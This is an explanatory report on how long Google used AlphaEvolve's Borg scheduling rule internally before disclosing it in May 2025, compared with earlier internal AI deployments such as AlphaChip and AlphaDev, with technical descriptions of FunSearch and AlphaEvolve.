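# Google's year of internal AlphaEvolve use before the May 2025 announcement

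## What Google disclosed in May 2025, and what "a year" refers to

On 14 May 2025 Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, announced AlphaEvolve, a system that improves computer programs by proposing changes and testing each one. The announcement covered new results in mathematics and four pieces of engineering for Google's own computers. In the announcement post, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind described one of the four, a scheduling rule AlphaEvolve had discovered, as "now in production for over a year" in Google's data centers, and said it recovered on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources.

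AlphaEvolve is an agent that combines Gemini, Google's family of large language models, with a program that prompts the model, runs its code and keeps the results. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the white paper that accompanied the post, describes how the agent works in a loop. An engineer first supplies a working program, marks the parts that the agent may change, and adds an evaluator, which is an automatic test that runs a proposed program and returns its scores. The agent then prompts Gemini with some earlier programs from a database, and Gemini replies with an edit. The agent applies the edit, runs the evaluator and stores the new program with its scores, so that later prompts can build on programs that scored well. Because bad edits score badly and drop out, Gemini can often be wrong without spoiling the outcome.

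Google applied this loop to its own infrastructure. The scheduling rule helps Borg, which assigns computing jobs across Google's data centers, choose a machine for each job. A kernel is a small, heavily used program that carries out one operation, such as matrix multiplication, on an accelerator chip. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up the work in a kernel that Google uses to train Gemini. It also simplified a circuit in the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's own AI accelerator chip, by editing the circuit's description in Verilog, a language engineers use to describe a circuit before software turns it into a chip layout. The fourth target was a graphics processor (GPU) version of FlashAttention, a kernel for the attention step at the core of most language models.

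A self-applied gain is an improvement that a developer's AI makes to the developer's own computing, chips, software or model training. Google sought one in all four cases. Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the company that built it, whether or not outsiders can use it. Outsiders could not use AlphaEvolve in May 2025, but Google was planning early access for selected academics and invited people to register their interest. Disclosure lag is the time between the first production use of an AI-made improvement and the first public statement that AI made it. The lag for the scheduling rule was more than twelve months, if the May 2025 post is taken as the first such statement.

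### Which work the year covers

The announcement contains two time phrases that are easy to confuse. Google DeepMind used "over a year" only for the scheduling rule. It used "over the past year" for the engineering work as a whole, in which it deployed AlphaEvolve's algorithms across data centers, hardware and software.

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Headline figure | In use by May 2025? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
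| Rule that ranks machines for Borg | 0.7% of worldwide compute recovered, on average | Yes, across the whole fleet | In production for "over a year", so by mid-May 2024 |
| Rule for dividing up a matrix-multiplication kernel in Gemini training | Kernel 23% faster; training time down 1% | Yes | No date; "over the past year" |
| Verilog for a TPU arithmetic circuit | None; the edit removed unnecessary bits | In the design of an "upcoming" TPU | No date for the edit or the chip |
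| Low-level GPU code for FlashAttention | Kernel up to 32.5% faster | No deployment claimed | None |

The scheduling rule must have been in production by mid-May 2024, a year before the announcement. People seldom write "over a year" when they mean more than two, so a start before May 2023 is unlikely. The release of FunSearch, the laboratory's previous program-writing system, suggests a narrower range. Google DeepMind (2023) announced it on 14 December 2023, and Novikov and colleagues present AlphaEvolve as a substantial enhancement of it. If Google put the rule into production only after that announcement, it did so within the next five months, and the disclosure lag was between 12 and 17 months. That assumption is quite uncertain, since a team can be well into a second system before it publishes the first.

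It is also unclear which event the year is counted from. Novikov and colleagues say that Google rolled the rule out to its entire fleet and that measurements afterward confirmed a simulator's predictions, but they don't date either step. If Google began with a few data centers, which would be prudent because every job depends on the system, "in production" may refer to those first machines. Google would then have been recovering the full 0.7% for less time than it had been using the rule.

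The white paper confirms that the kernel was in production use but gives no start date. The announcement's phrase "over the past year" suggests it had been in use for up to twelve months, but that is not a firm limit, because the same sentence lists the data centers, where the scheduling rule had been running for longer. The TPU edit was part of the design of an upcoming chip, so Google disclosed it before any production use. The attention code had a measured speed-up, but the announcement presents its benefit as "future savings", and Novikov and colleagues write only of the potential to build such optimizations into existing compilers. Of the four improvements, the kernel and the scheduling rule were certainly in use in May 2025, and only the scheduling rule had demonstrably been in use for a year.

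The rule that AlphaEvolve found, a fixed piece of code, ran in production for that year. Borg does not call Gemini when it places a job, so Google could have switched the agent off after it found the rule without losing any of the 0.7%. The year of production use therefore shows that some form of AlphaEvolve existed and worked before mid-May 2024, but not that Google used the agent continuously for a year.

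### An early version, and probably an older model

Novikov and colleagues attribute the scheduling rule to "an early version of AlphaEvolve", which was not the system Google presented. They do not name the model behind that early version. The version they describe in detail combines Gemini 2.0 Flash, which quickly produces many candidate edits, with Gemini 2.0 Pro, which is more capable and produces fewer but better ones.

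Judging by the dates, the model used to find the scheduling rule was very probably older than Gemini 2.0, the generation in use when the team wrote the white paper a year or more later. Google had to run the search, test the result on workloads that the search had not seen and prepare the rollout, all before mid-May 2024, which puts the search in early 2024 or before. The white paper's wording is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Novikov and colleagues credit Gemini by name with the kernel (Gemini "optimizes its own training process") and with the TPU circuit ("Gemini's first direct contribution"), but mention only AlphaEvolve when they describe the scheduling rule. FunSearch had used Codey, a version of PaLM 2, the model family before Gemini, according to *FunSearch*, the slides of a conference talk by Romera-Paredes (2024). It is unclear whether the early AlphaEvolve still used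 Codey or had moved to a first Gemini model.

The scheduling rule is also simple enough that an older system could have found it. In the white paper, it is a seven-line Python function that takes a job's needs and a machine's free capacity and returns a score. According to the same paper, FunSearch could evolve a single Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines. The published AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole files, hundreds of lines long, in any programming language, but the scheduling rule doesn't require that. Novikov and colleagues credit the rule to AlphaEvolve rather than FunSearch, so the early version of AlphaEvolve presumably differed from FunSearch in some way, but they don't describe how.

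The system Google had in early 2024 was weaker than the one it announced in May 2025, but it was good enough to produce a gain across Google's entire own fleet. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve does better as the underlying model improves, which makes it more notable that its most widely applied result came before the models Google was using at the time of the announcement.

### What the developers have said about dates

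The technology news site VentureBeat blurred the distinction on launch day by reporting that AlphaEvolve as a whole had been quietly at work inside Google for over a year. Read generously, this is true of the early version, but most people would take it to cover the agent and everything it had produced, when the original statement was about one rule. VentureBeat interviewed two of the developers, Matej Balog and Alexander Novikov, but the article does not attribute the claim to either of them, and neither gives a date in the passages it quotes. Balog did say that in his earlier machine-learning work he had not seen a scientific tool have real-world impact at this scale so quickly.

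Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's science work, told *Nature* that AlphaEvolve had "had substantial impact" inside the company. The *Nature* report, reprinted in Scientific American as *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*, gives the 0.7% figure but no start date. In it, Huan Sun, an AI researcher at the Ohio State University, said she would stay sceptical until a broader community had tested the system. Her caution also applies to the infrastructure figures and to the statement that the rule had been running for over a year, since Google took the measurements on machines that nobody else can inspect.

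Kohli came closest to giving a history of the project in a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*. He traced the work to the period before FunSearch, when his team was looking at practical problems inside Google, including how to schedule data-center jobs. A neural network trained by trial and error might have scheduled the jobs better, he said, but engineers could not have debugged it when something broke. They wanted code they could read, which was part of the reason for having a language model search for programs. On this account, scheduling was among the problems that led Google to build such systems, which makes an early rollout less surprising. Kohli did not say when the rollout happened.

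Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report dated 7 May 2026, says that Google has "since" deployed algorithms across critical parts of its infrastructure. The word "since" is hard to reconcile with a rule that was in production a year before AlphaEvolve was introduced. The report adds no dates for any of the four applications disclosed in 2025.

### What outsiders heard in the meantime

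Google discussed the subject publicly during these years. When Google DeepMind announced FunSearch in December 2023, it said the system had found better algorithms for bin packing, the problem of fitting items of different sizes into as few containers as possible, and gave "making data centers more efficient" as an example of their use. The FunSearch paper, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, mentions potential applications to job scheduling. The rule was in production by May 2024 at the latest. Romera-Paredes's slides from that year list the allocation of computing jobs in data centers as a real-world case of bin packing but don't mention a deployment.

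An attentive reader could therefore have guessed in 2024 that Google might try this on Borg, but could not have learned from these sources that Google had done it or that the gain was 0.7% of the fleet. We can't tell from the published wording whether the data-center remark in December 2023 was a hope that preceded the work on Borg, or whether the work was already under way and the authors chose a general phrase.

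Neither the announcement nor the white paper gives a reason for the timing. Google may have wanted a long production record before making a claim about its whole fleet. It may have waited until it had a paper that included mathematics, or it may have seen a competitive advantage in keeping quiet. These explanations have different implications for how much else a company in Google's position might withhold, and for how long.

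Outsiders can measure the delay in announcing the scheduling rule only because Google eventually disclosed the rule. A comparison of announced cases leaves out any improvements that AI developers made to their own operations and never disclosed. The scheduling rule does show that a large AI developer can run an AI-made improvement across its data centers for a year with no more than hints in public. Whether a year was unusual for Google depends on how quickly it reported the earlier AI systems it used on its own infrastructure.

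## 2016 to 2024: earlier AI systems used on Google's own infrastructure, and when each was reported

When Google announced AlphaEvolve, it had been applying AI to its own data centers and chips for almost nine years. The earliest system covered here managed data-center cooling, and Google reported it within months of starting to use it. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) announced the system on 20 July 2016. It used neural networks to predict how efficiently a data center would run, and recommended cooling actions based on those predictions. Other networks forecast the building's temperature and pressure for the next hour, according to Silicon UK's *Google Uses DeepMind AI To Slash Data Centre Energy Use*. These forecasts were meant to keep the recommendations from pushing the building past its operating limits.

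Google tested the system in a live data center by switching the recommendations on and off. ACHR News' *Machine Learning Reduces Google Data Center Cooling Bill* (2016) reports that the system cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. This reduced the building's overhead, the energy used by everything except the computers, by 15%. An on-off test is fairly good evidence because it compares a building with itself, but Google ran the test and chose the "typical day" it published. Business Insider's *Google is using DeepMind's AI to slash its enormous electricity bill* reported that Google had been using the system on parts of its data centers "over the last few months". Google's use of the system therefore became public a few months after it began, though the exact start date isn't given.

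### AlphaChip: placing components as a game

AlphaChip, which arranges components on a chip, is the best documented of the earlier systems and also the most disputed. Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks. Each TPU block in Google's tests held up to a few hundred macros (large components such as memory arrays) and millions of standard cells (tiny logic gates). A netlist records how these components connect. Placement means positioning them so that the wires are short, there is room to route them, and signals arrive on time.

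Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2020) turned this task into a sequential game in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more. Here the agent starts with an empty grid and places one macro per turn, largest first. A mask blocks any grid cell where the macro would overlap another or make the area too full. Once all the macros are placed, a simpler method positions the standard cells in clusters, treating connections as springs that pull related components together. The agent gets no reward until the layout is complete.

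*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021), the version published in *Nature*, puts the number of possible ways to place 1,000 clusters on 1,000 grid cells at more than $10^{2500}$, compared with $10^{360}$ possibilities for the board game Go. The grid and the components to be placed also change with every chip block.

Ideally the reward would come from the commercial software that engineers use to check a layout, but that software can take up to 72 hours for a single layout and the agent needs tens of thousands of examples. Mirhoseini and colleagues therefore used a proxy, a rough score that a computer can work out quickly:

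$$R = -\text{wirelength} - \lambda\,\text{congestion} - \gamma\,\text{density}$$

The program calculates wirelength by drawing the smallest rectangle around each set of connected points, adding its width to its height, and taking a weighted sum over all the connections. Congestion estimates how heavily wires would crowd the busiest 10% of grid cells. Density measures how tightly components fill the grid. Both weights, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$, were 0.01 in the *Nature* experiments. The 2020 preprint used density only as a hard limit. The *Nature* version kept that limit and also added density to the score.

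A graph neural network, which processes items and the links between them, lets the agent apply what it learned on one chip to another. The network gives each component a list of numbers that encodes its type, size and position. For each connection, it combines the numbers of the two components joined. It then updates each component's numbers from the average of its connections, and repeats both steps. The team first trained this network to predict the reward for 10,000 finished layouts. They then used it as the front end of the agent, trained the agent on 20 TPU blocks (pre-training), and trained it further on each new block for up to six hours (fine-tuning).

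The *Nature* paper compares the agent's layouts for five TPU blocks it had not seen in training with the layouts Google's engineers had made for the previous TPU. On all five blocks, the agent's slowest signal path missed its deadline by less than the engineers' did. The agent's total wirelength was shorter on three blocks and marginally longer on two, but its total timing violations were worse on three. These results support the paper's claim that the layouts were "superior or comparable" to human ones, though more "comparable" than "superior". The larger gain may have been in time, since the engineers' layouts had taken months.

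### When the public learned of AlphaChip

The preprint appeared in April 2020. It described the method in detail and reported tests on TPU blocks, but presented these as an evaluation, not a production deployment. In the *Nature* paper, published on 9 June 2021, Mirhoseini and colleagues wrote that their layouts were in the "product tapeout" of a TPU. A tapeout is the finished design that a company sends to the chip factory.

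The disclosure lag is hard to determine because the paper does not date the tapeout or name the chip. It calls the chip both a "recent-generation" and the "next generation" TPU, so the chip may or may not have been running in data centers when the paper was published. If the preprint would have mentioned a tapeout that had already happened, the tapeout came after April 2020 and the lag was at most about 14 months. Counted from the day the chips began work, the lag could have been much shorter, or there may have been none.

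On the strict definition, AlphaChip's lag could have been as long as the minimum lag for AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule. But AlphaChip is not an earlier case of the same silence, because outsiders knew much more about it in the meantime. From April 2020 anyone could read how the agent worked, what it optimized and that Google was trying it on TPU blocks. In January 2022 Google also released a code framework called Circuit Training, though with pieces missing. By contrast, the FunSearch paper gave readers at most a hint that Google might use evolved code to schedule jobs.

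Google gave more detail in September 2024, in an addendum to the *Nature* paper. Google DeepMind's accompanying post, *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, introduced the name AlphaChip and reported its use in three TPU generations (v5e, v5p and Trillium) and in Axion, a general-purpose data-center processor. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*, AlphaChip laid out 10 blocks of v5e, with wires 3.2% shorter on average than in the human engineers' layouts, and 25 blocks of Trillium, with wires 6.2% shorter.

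Both numbers rose from the earlier chip to the later one, but neither measures the benefit to Google. Shorter wires tend to save power and time, but the post gives no figure for either saving on any finished chip. Google also did not say when it fixed the layouts for each generation, so the reporting lag for the later chips is unknown, though the public had known since 2021 that Google used the method in production.

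### The dispute over AlphaChip's value

Researchers outside Google had trouble reproducing the *Nature* results from the start because Google kept the TPU blocks confidential. In the most thorough attempt, a group centered on the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt missing parts of Google's code and ran it on public chip designs. The group later revised its study, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023), with results up to November 2025.

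They mainly compared AlphaChip with simulated annealing, an optimization method from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. They used three designs in three manufacturing technologies, for nine cases, and fine-tuned AlphaChip from the pre-trained model Google had released in 2024. Annealing got a better proxy score in six cases and shorter final wires in seven. AlphaChip did better on total timing violations in six. Human experts generally beat AlphaChip on the larger designs, and a commercial placement tool from Cadence produced the shortest wires in eight of the nine cases.

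The difference in computing time was even larger. On one design, AlphaChip used the equivalent of about 21,500 processor-hours, while annealing used about 900 and the Cadence tool fewer than three. Cheng and colleagues also found that, among good layouts, the proxy score was a poor predictor of the finished chip's quality. Its rank correlation was 0.40 with final wirelength but only 0.09 with total timing violations, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relation. An agent can therefore improve its proxy score without making a much better chip.

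Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, had replied to an earlier version of this work. Cheng and colleagues list five of their objections:

- the earlier study had not gone through peer review;
- it left out pre-training;
- some training runs may have stopped too soon;
- the chip technologies were older than the one in Google's public example;
- the computing resources were too small.

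The objection about pre-training was serious because learning from earlier chips is the central idea of AlphaChip. Cheng and colleagues answered that Google had not released the means to pre-train when they ran the first study, and that Google had described training from scratch as sufficient in its instructions. The revised study, which passed peer review, addressed this and the other objections by using pre-trained models, twice the recommended training, more machines and 7-nanometer designs. It reached the same conclusions. Pre-training did allow the agent to finish a design with 532 macros on which training from scratch had failed, but annealing still produced a better layout.

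The San Diego group could not test whether AlphaChip works better on TPU blocks than on public designs, because it had neither the 20 TPU blocks used to train Google's released model nor the blocks in the *Nature* comparison. The group pre-trained on variations of a few public designs instead, a much narrower set. On the one public Google example it had, a small processor called Ariane, it matched and slightly improved on Google's own proxy score, so it is unlikely that the group ran the software badly, and annealing still beat AlphaChip there.

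*Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (Markov, 2024), a critical review of the evidence, reports that a second team inside Google had access to 20 TPU blocks and found little benefit from pre-training. The team also concluded from its public benchmarks that annealing beat the published method. Although Google was open about AlphaChip early on, it declined to approve the team's critical paper for publication. A copy became public in 2022.

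Google's researchers could test AlphaChip on real TPU blocks against the layouts of Google's own engineers, which nobody outside the company could do. *That Chip Has Sailed* relies heavily on this production record, pointing out that Google adopted AlphaChip for a greater share of blocks in each new TPU generation and that its margin over human experts grew. Repeated adoption is some evidence in AlphaChip's favor, because engineers who have to deliver a working chip have little reason to keep using a tool that makes it worse, but it doesn't show that AlphaChip beat the alternatives. Markov suggests that Google may have used it on blocks that don't limit a chip's speed, run it many times and kept the best layout, or reused it across revisions of one design, where pre-training helps most. These are conjectures, and Markov had no access to the production record.

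In September 2023, *Nature* attached a note to the paper warning readers that others had questioned its performance claims. It removed the note a year later, when the addendum appeared. Markov was still unconvinced, and told *Communications of the ACM* that some of the deficiencies remained after the addendum.

Both sides' results could be correct, despite the tone of the dispute. AlphaChip could have shortened the wires in Trillium by 6.2% relative to Google's engineers, even if a commercial tool, or annealing with enough computing time, would have shortened them further. Google disclosed early that it had gained from using AlphaChip on its own chips, but it didn't give outsiders the means to measure that gain. It could settle much of the dispute by running the competing methods on a few TPU blocks and publishing the results, or by releasing sanitized versions of the blocks. Until then,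 it is reasonably well established that Google deployed AlphaChip, but not how large its advantage is over other automated methods.

### AlphaZero on Borg and AlphaDev's sorting code

On 12 June 2023, Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* described trials of AlphaZero, a program first built to play chess, shogi and Go, on Borg, the system that AlphaEvolve later improved. Borg used the same hand-written rules for every mixture of jobs. AlphaZero learned patterns in the incoming jobs and tailored its rules to different mixtures, aiming to make decisions with long-term benefits. Google DeepMind reported that this could reduce the proportion of underused hardware by "up to 19%".

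The 19% is a best-case reduction in underused hardware alone, so it is not comparable with AlphaEvolve's 0.7% of all computing resources. If, hypothetically, 5% of the hardware were underused, a 19% reduction would free a little under 1% of the total. The AlphaZero result also came from "experimental trials". The post does not date them or indicate that Google put the system into production, so there is no production date from which to measure a disclosure lag. Pushmeet Kohli later said that engineers could not have debugged a neural scheduler, which would be a plausible reason not to deploy one, though he did not mention these trials.

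AlphaDev is a closer precedent for AlphaEvolve, because it too produced code that ran without the AI that had found it. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) extended AlphaZero to play AssemblyGame, in which the agent builds a program out of low-level processor instructions. AlphaDev found faster sorting routines, which went into the LLVM project's standard C++ library. Google DeepMind reports speed gains of 70% for short sequences and about 1.7% for sequences of more than 250,000 items. AlphaDev also achieved a 30% speed gain for one range of hashing functions, which programs use to store and look up data, and Google added that code to its open-source Abseil library.

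The sorting code seems to have been public for more than a year before people learned that an AI had found it. DeepMind submitted it in January 2022 and outside reviewers spent two months examining it, according to *Google DeepMind’s game-playing AI just found another way to make code faster* (2023), a press article reposted by Lifeboat Foundation. That would put its acceptance around March 2022. Mankowitz and Michi (2023) announced the AI's role in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* on 7 June 2023, roughly 15 months later. This estimate depends on a single press account and assumes that the submission did not credit an AI.

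Journal publication explains much of that interval. *Nature* received the AlphaDev manuscript on 25 July 2022 and published it more than ten months later, and authors often hold back an announcement until the journal publishes the paper. They can announce earlier, as the AlphaChip team did by posting a preprint more than six months before *Nature* received its paper. The delay also withheld less from outsiders than a delay in reporting on private infrastructure would have. Anyone could inspect, time and use the sorting code, and the only thing they didn't know was that an AI had written it.

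### How the lags compare

Google took more than a year to report its use of AlphaEvolve, which was not out of character given these earlier cases. It probably took about as long to report AlphaDev's sorting code, but only a few months to report the cooling system. The other dates are too incomplete to establish a normal interval. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule differs from AlphaDev's code mainly in that it ran only on private machines, so outsiders could not see the change or its origin.

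| System | Entered production use | Public learned of AI's role | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center cooling | A few months before the announcement; exact date unknown | 20 July 2016 | A few months |
| AlphaChip, first TPU | Unknown; in a tapeout by June 2021 | Method: April 2020. Production use: 9 June 2021 | Unknown; about 14 months at most if the tapeout followed the preprint |
| AlphaChip, TPU v5e, v5p and Trillium | Unknown | Production use of the method: June 2021. These chips: September 2024 | Unknown |
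| AlphaZero on Borg | Unknown; only trials reported | 12 June 2023 | None measurable |
| AlphaDev, sorting | About March 2022, on one press account | 7 June 2023 | About 15 months |
| AlphaDev, hashing | Unknown | By 12 June 2023 | Unknown |
| AlphaEvolve, scheduling rule | By mid-May 2024 | 14 May 2025 | More than 12 months; probably no more than 17 |

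## From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve, and the scheduling rule that went live first

AlphaDev found its sorting code by playing a game with processor instructions. The Borg scheduling rule came from a different line of work, which Google DeepMind had made public with FunSearch in December 2023. Bin packing was one of the first problems the FunSearch team tried.

### FunSearch and bin packing

A FunSearch user writes most of a program by hand and leaves one short function for the system to improve. In the bin-packing program, items arrive one at a time. For each item, the fixed code finds the bins with enough room, calls the function to get a priority for each, and puts the item in the bin with the highest priority. According to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, this arrangement improves results because the language model works only on the deciding step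 and has fewer chances to break the rest of the program.

FunSearch began its search for a packing function with best fit, a standard rule that puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it. It then repeated the same steps many times. It drew two earlier functions from its database, favoring high scorers, and put them in a prompt in order of score, labelled as versions 0 and 1. The model wrote the next version. FunSearch ran the new function on sample problems and stored it with its score, unless the function crashed, ran too long or produced an invalid packing.

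A search that always builds on its current best function soon produces near-copies of it. To prevent this, FunSearch keeps several populations of functions, called islands, that evolve separately. It periodically empties the half of the islands whose best functions score lowest and restarts each with a copy of a good function from a surviving island.

The team measured how many more bins each rule used than a theoretical minimum. On four standard sets of test problems, best fit used between 4.9% and 6.1% more than the minimum, and the evolved function between 2.5% and 5.3% more. The gap was wider on problems with 100,000 items whose sizes followed a pattern common in real scheduling, where best fit used 3.79% more and the evolved function 0.03% more. For the standard sets, the team evolved the function only on problems of the smallest size, but its advantage over best fit grew on the larger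 ones, which is good evidence that the search had found a general rule rather than one fitted to its examples.

Several of the evolved functions share a strategy that a programmer can understand by reading the code. They put an item in the fullest bin only if it will fill that bin almost completely. Otherwise they usually put it in a bin with more room, which avoids leaving small gaps that later items are unlikely to fill.

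These problems were simulated, and each item had only one size, whereas a computing job needs both processor time and memory. The structure is otherwise very close to Borg's. In both, a short function takes an item and a container and returns a priority, and fixed code does the rest. Google DeepMind's white paper on AlphaEvolve credits five people with leading the scheduling work, and two of them, Mohammadamin Barekatain and Pengming Wang, also co-wrote the FunSearch paper. The step from the published problem to the production scheduler was therefore probably short, at least on the research side.

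### What AlphaEvolve changed

The white paper compares the two systems' typical behavior:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code the system can change | One function of 10 to 20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | Any |
| Model samples per search | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to test one candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on accelerator chips |
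| Scores it can improve | One | Several at once |
| What the prompt contains | Earlier solutions | Earlier solutions, background material and test results |
| Effect of using a larger model | No benefit | Better results |

With fewer samples to test, each test can use more computing. Google DeepMind puts the practical limit at around 100 hours of computing per candidate. At that rate, a million candidates would take 100 million hours, while a few thousand would take a few hundred thousand, which a company of Google's size might well devote to a program that runs across its data centers. Many infrastructure problems need tests of this kind, since the only reliable way to learn how fast a program runs on a chip may be to run it there.

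Using several scores at once helps when engineers want more than one improvement, such as a circuit that is smaller and uses less power. The developers also found that adding scores often improved results on the one they cared about most. They tentatively suggest that this happens because programs that do well on different measures tend to have different structures, which gives the model more varied examples.

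FunSearch used a small, fast model and compensated by drawing many samples from it. Its team reported that the choice of model made little difference. AlphaEvolve depends much more on the model and performs better with a stronger one.

### The loop, step by step

The engineer uses comments to mark the blocks of the starting program that can change. Everything outside those blocks stays fixed, including the evaluator. The starting code must run, but it can be as crude as a function that always returns the same number.

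AlphaEvolve then builds a prompt. In the white paper's example, the program being improved trains a network to classify images. The prompt shows an earlier version, which classified 79.6% of the images correctly, and the current version, which reached 86.2%. It also contains a request for an improvement and an explanation of the format for edits. Users can add equations, code or research papers as background, as well as alternative phrasings, from which AlphaEvolve picks at random to vary the prompts. In an optional feature called meta-prompt evolution, the model writes instructions for future prompts, and AlphaEvolve evolves these instructions in a separate database.

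The model replies with one or more edits. Each edit gives the exact lines to find and the lines to replace them with, so the model can change a few lines of a long file without copying the rest. In the image example, it enlarges the network from three blocks of layers to six and changes the training method. When the code is very short, the engineer can have the model write the whole block instead.

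Next, AlphaEvolve applies the edits and tests the resulting program, often in stages. A quick, small-scale run catches broken programs, and a program moves on to each harder test only if it has done well enough so far. Most bad ideas therefore use very little computing time. Some qualities, such as simplicity, are hard to express in a test. For these, the engineer can have a language model grade the program and either add the grade to the scores or reject programs that fall short.

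Finally, AlphaEvolve stores the program, its scores and its output in a database. The database has to supply good programs for later prompts while keeping them varied. Its design draws on FunSearch's islands and on MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts programs into categories and keeps the best in each. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which describes using AlphaEvolve to speed up computing on encrypted data, gives program length and code complexity as examples of properties that define the categories. A short program can then survive alongside a longer one that scores slightly higher, and may prove the better starting point.

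*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this process to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations and the evaluator determining which programs survive. Improvements can build up over many rounds; the program that found new ways to multiply matrices took 15 successive mutations to produce. AlphaEvolve also runs many steps in parallel, so the model can write new candidates while others are being tested.

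This is the loop as it stood in May 2025, and the early version that found the scheduling rule may have worked differently.

### Which parts of the loop matter

The developers ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to measure how much it contributes. They used two mathematical tasks, the search for faster ways to multiply matrices and the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. They ran each version three times with different random seeds.

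On both tasks they removed evolution, by giving the model the same initial program every time, and they removed the background material from the prompt. On matrix multiplication alone they tried three further changes:

- switching off meta-prompt evolution;
- letting AlphaEvolve change only one function, the one that measures error, instead of the whole file;
- using a single small model instead of a mixture of small and large ones.

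Performance fell in every case, and Google DeepMind concludes that each part is responsible for "a significant improvement". That is plausible for these two tasks, but three runs are too few to rank the parts confidently, and neither task resembles scheduling.

An independent study, *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026), gives a reason for more caution. It tested two very simple alternatives on nine of the mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper. In the simpler one, a model writes many programs independently and the researchers keep the best. In the other, the model writes a batch of programs, then writes another batch after seeing a random selection of the earlier ones that ran successfully, whatever their scores. AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so the main comparison was with ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system. Each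 method had a budget of $20 per problem.

The batch method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and the simplest method did so on four. The batch method also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four, probably with much less money. It did far worse on the 11-dimensional kissing number problem, reaching 438 spheres to AlphaEvolve's 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert guidance, so the difference can't be attributed to evolution alone, though Google's ablation suggests that evolution helped.

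The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because Google's ablation compared evolution with starting afresh every time, whereas the batch method builds on earlier programs but ignores their scores when picking them. Building on earlier programs may matter a good deal, and more than having an elaborate way to select them. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so the margins between the methods are uncertain.

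How people set up a problem made a larger difference. On one problem, where lower is better, every method improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers reformulated the problem, every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. Expert hints in the prompt also mattered. ShinkaEvolve found its best known circle packing in all three runs with hints and in one of three without them.

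*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) disputes how widely these findings apply. It notes that the simple methods did not consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve in any area, and reports that they did worse in the three areas it examined. But the paper also gives little support to elaborate evolution, because it presents its own simple method as the better alternative.

Nobody has published such a comparison for Borg. The scheduling rule is a formula with two inputs, so the search space was much smaller than in most of the mathematical problems. A simpler search might well have found the same rule once Google had framed the problem and built a good test for it. If so, the gain depended at least as much on Google's simulator and records of past workloads, which outsiders didn't have, as on the agent.

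### The need for an automatic evaluator

AlphaEvolve's main limitation, according to its developers, is that it needs a problem for which someone can write an automatic evaluator. Without scores, it can't select which of several thousand programs to build on. Mathematics and computing offer many suitable problems. In the natural sciences, researchers can simulate or automate only some experiments, and AlphaEvolve can't be used where a person has to run each test by hand. A language model can grade ideas in place of a test, but the developers had not optimized AlphaEvolve for that.

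It also helps if the score shows small improvements. The FunSearch team cited theorem proving as a poor fit for its method because it was unclear how to score an incomplete proof.

Writing the evaluator can be the hardest part of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead to valid solutions. Many details became clear only after they saw early results.

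Scheduling meets these requirements unusually well. A computer can replay a record of past jobs, apply a candidate rule and measure how much capacity goes to waste. Even a small improvement to the rule shows up in this score.

### How Borg chose machines before AlphaEvolve

Google's engineers had been improving Borg's placement rules by hand for years. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes groups of machines called cells, with a median size of about 10,000. To place a job, Borg first looks for machines that can run it, then scores them and picks the best. To save time in a large cell, it examines machines in random order and stops when it has found enough suitable ones.

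The scoring had already gone through at least two designs by 2015. The original spread work across all machines, which left each one room for a sudden rise in demand but made it hard to find enough space on one machine for a large job. The opposite approach, best fit, packs machines tightly and leaves some nearly empty for large jobs, but it works badly when people misjudge what their jobs need or when a job's demand comes in bursts.

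Google had settled on a hybrid designed to reduce stranded resources, meaning capacity on a machine that no job can use because another resource there has run out. For instance, a machine with 48 GB of free memory but no free processors can't take another job. Verma and colleagues reported that the hybrid packed jobs about 3–5% more efficiently than best fit.

AlphaEvolve therefore began with a problem that Google understood well. Its starting program was the rule then in production, which may or may not have been the 2015 hybrid. Any remaining gain was likely to be small, but Verma and colleagues wrote that raising utilization by a few percentage points could save millions of dollars, and Google's fleet has presumably grown a great deal since then.

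### The scheduling rule

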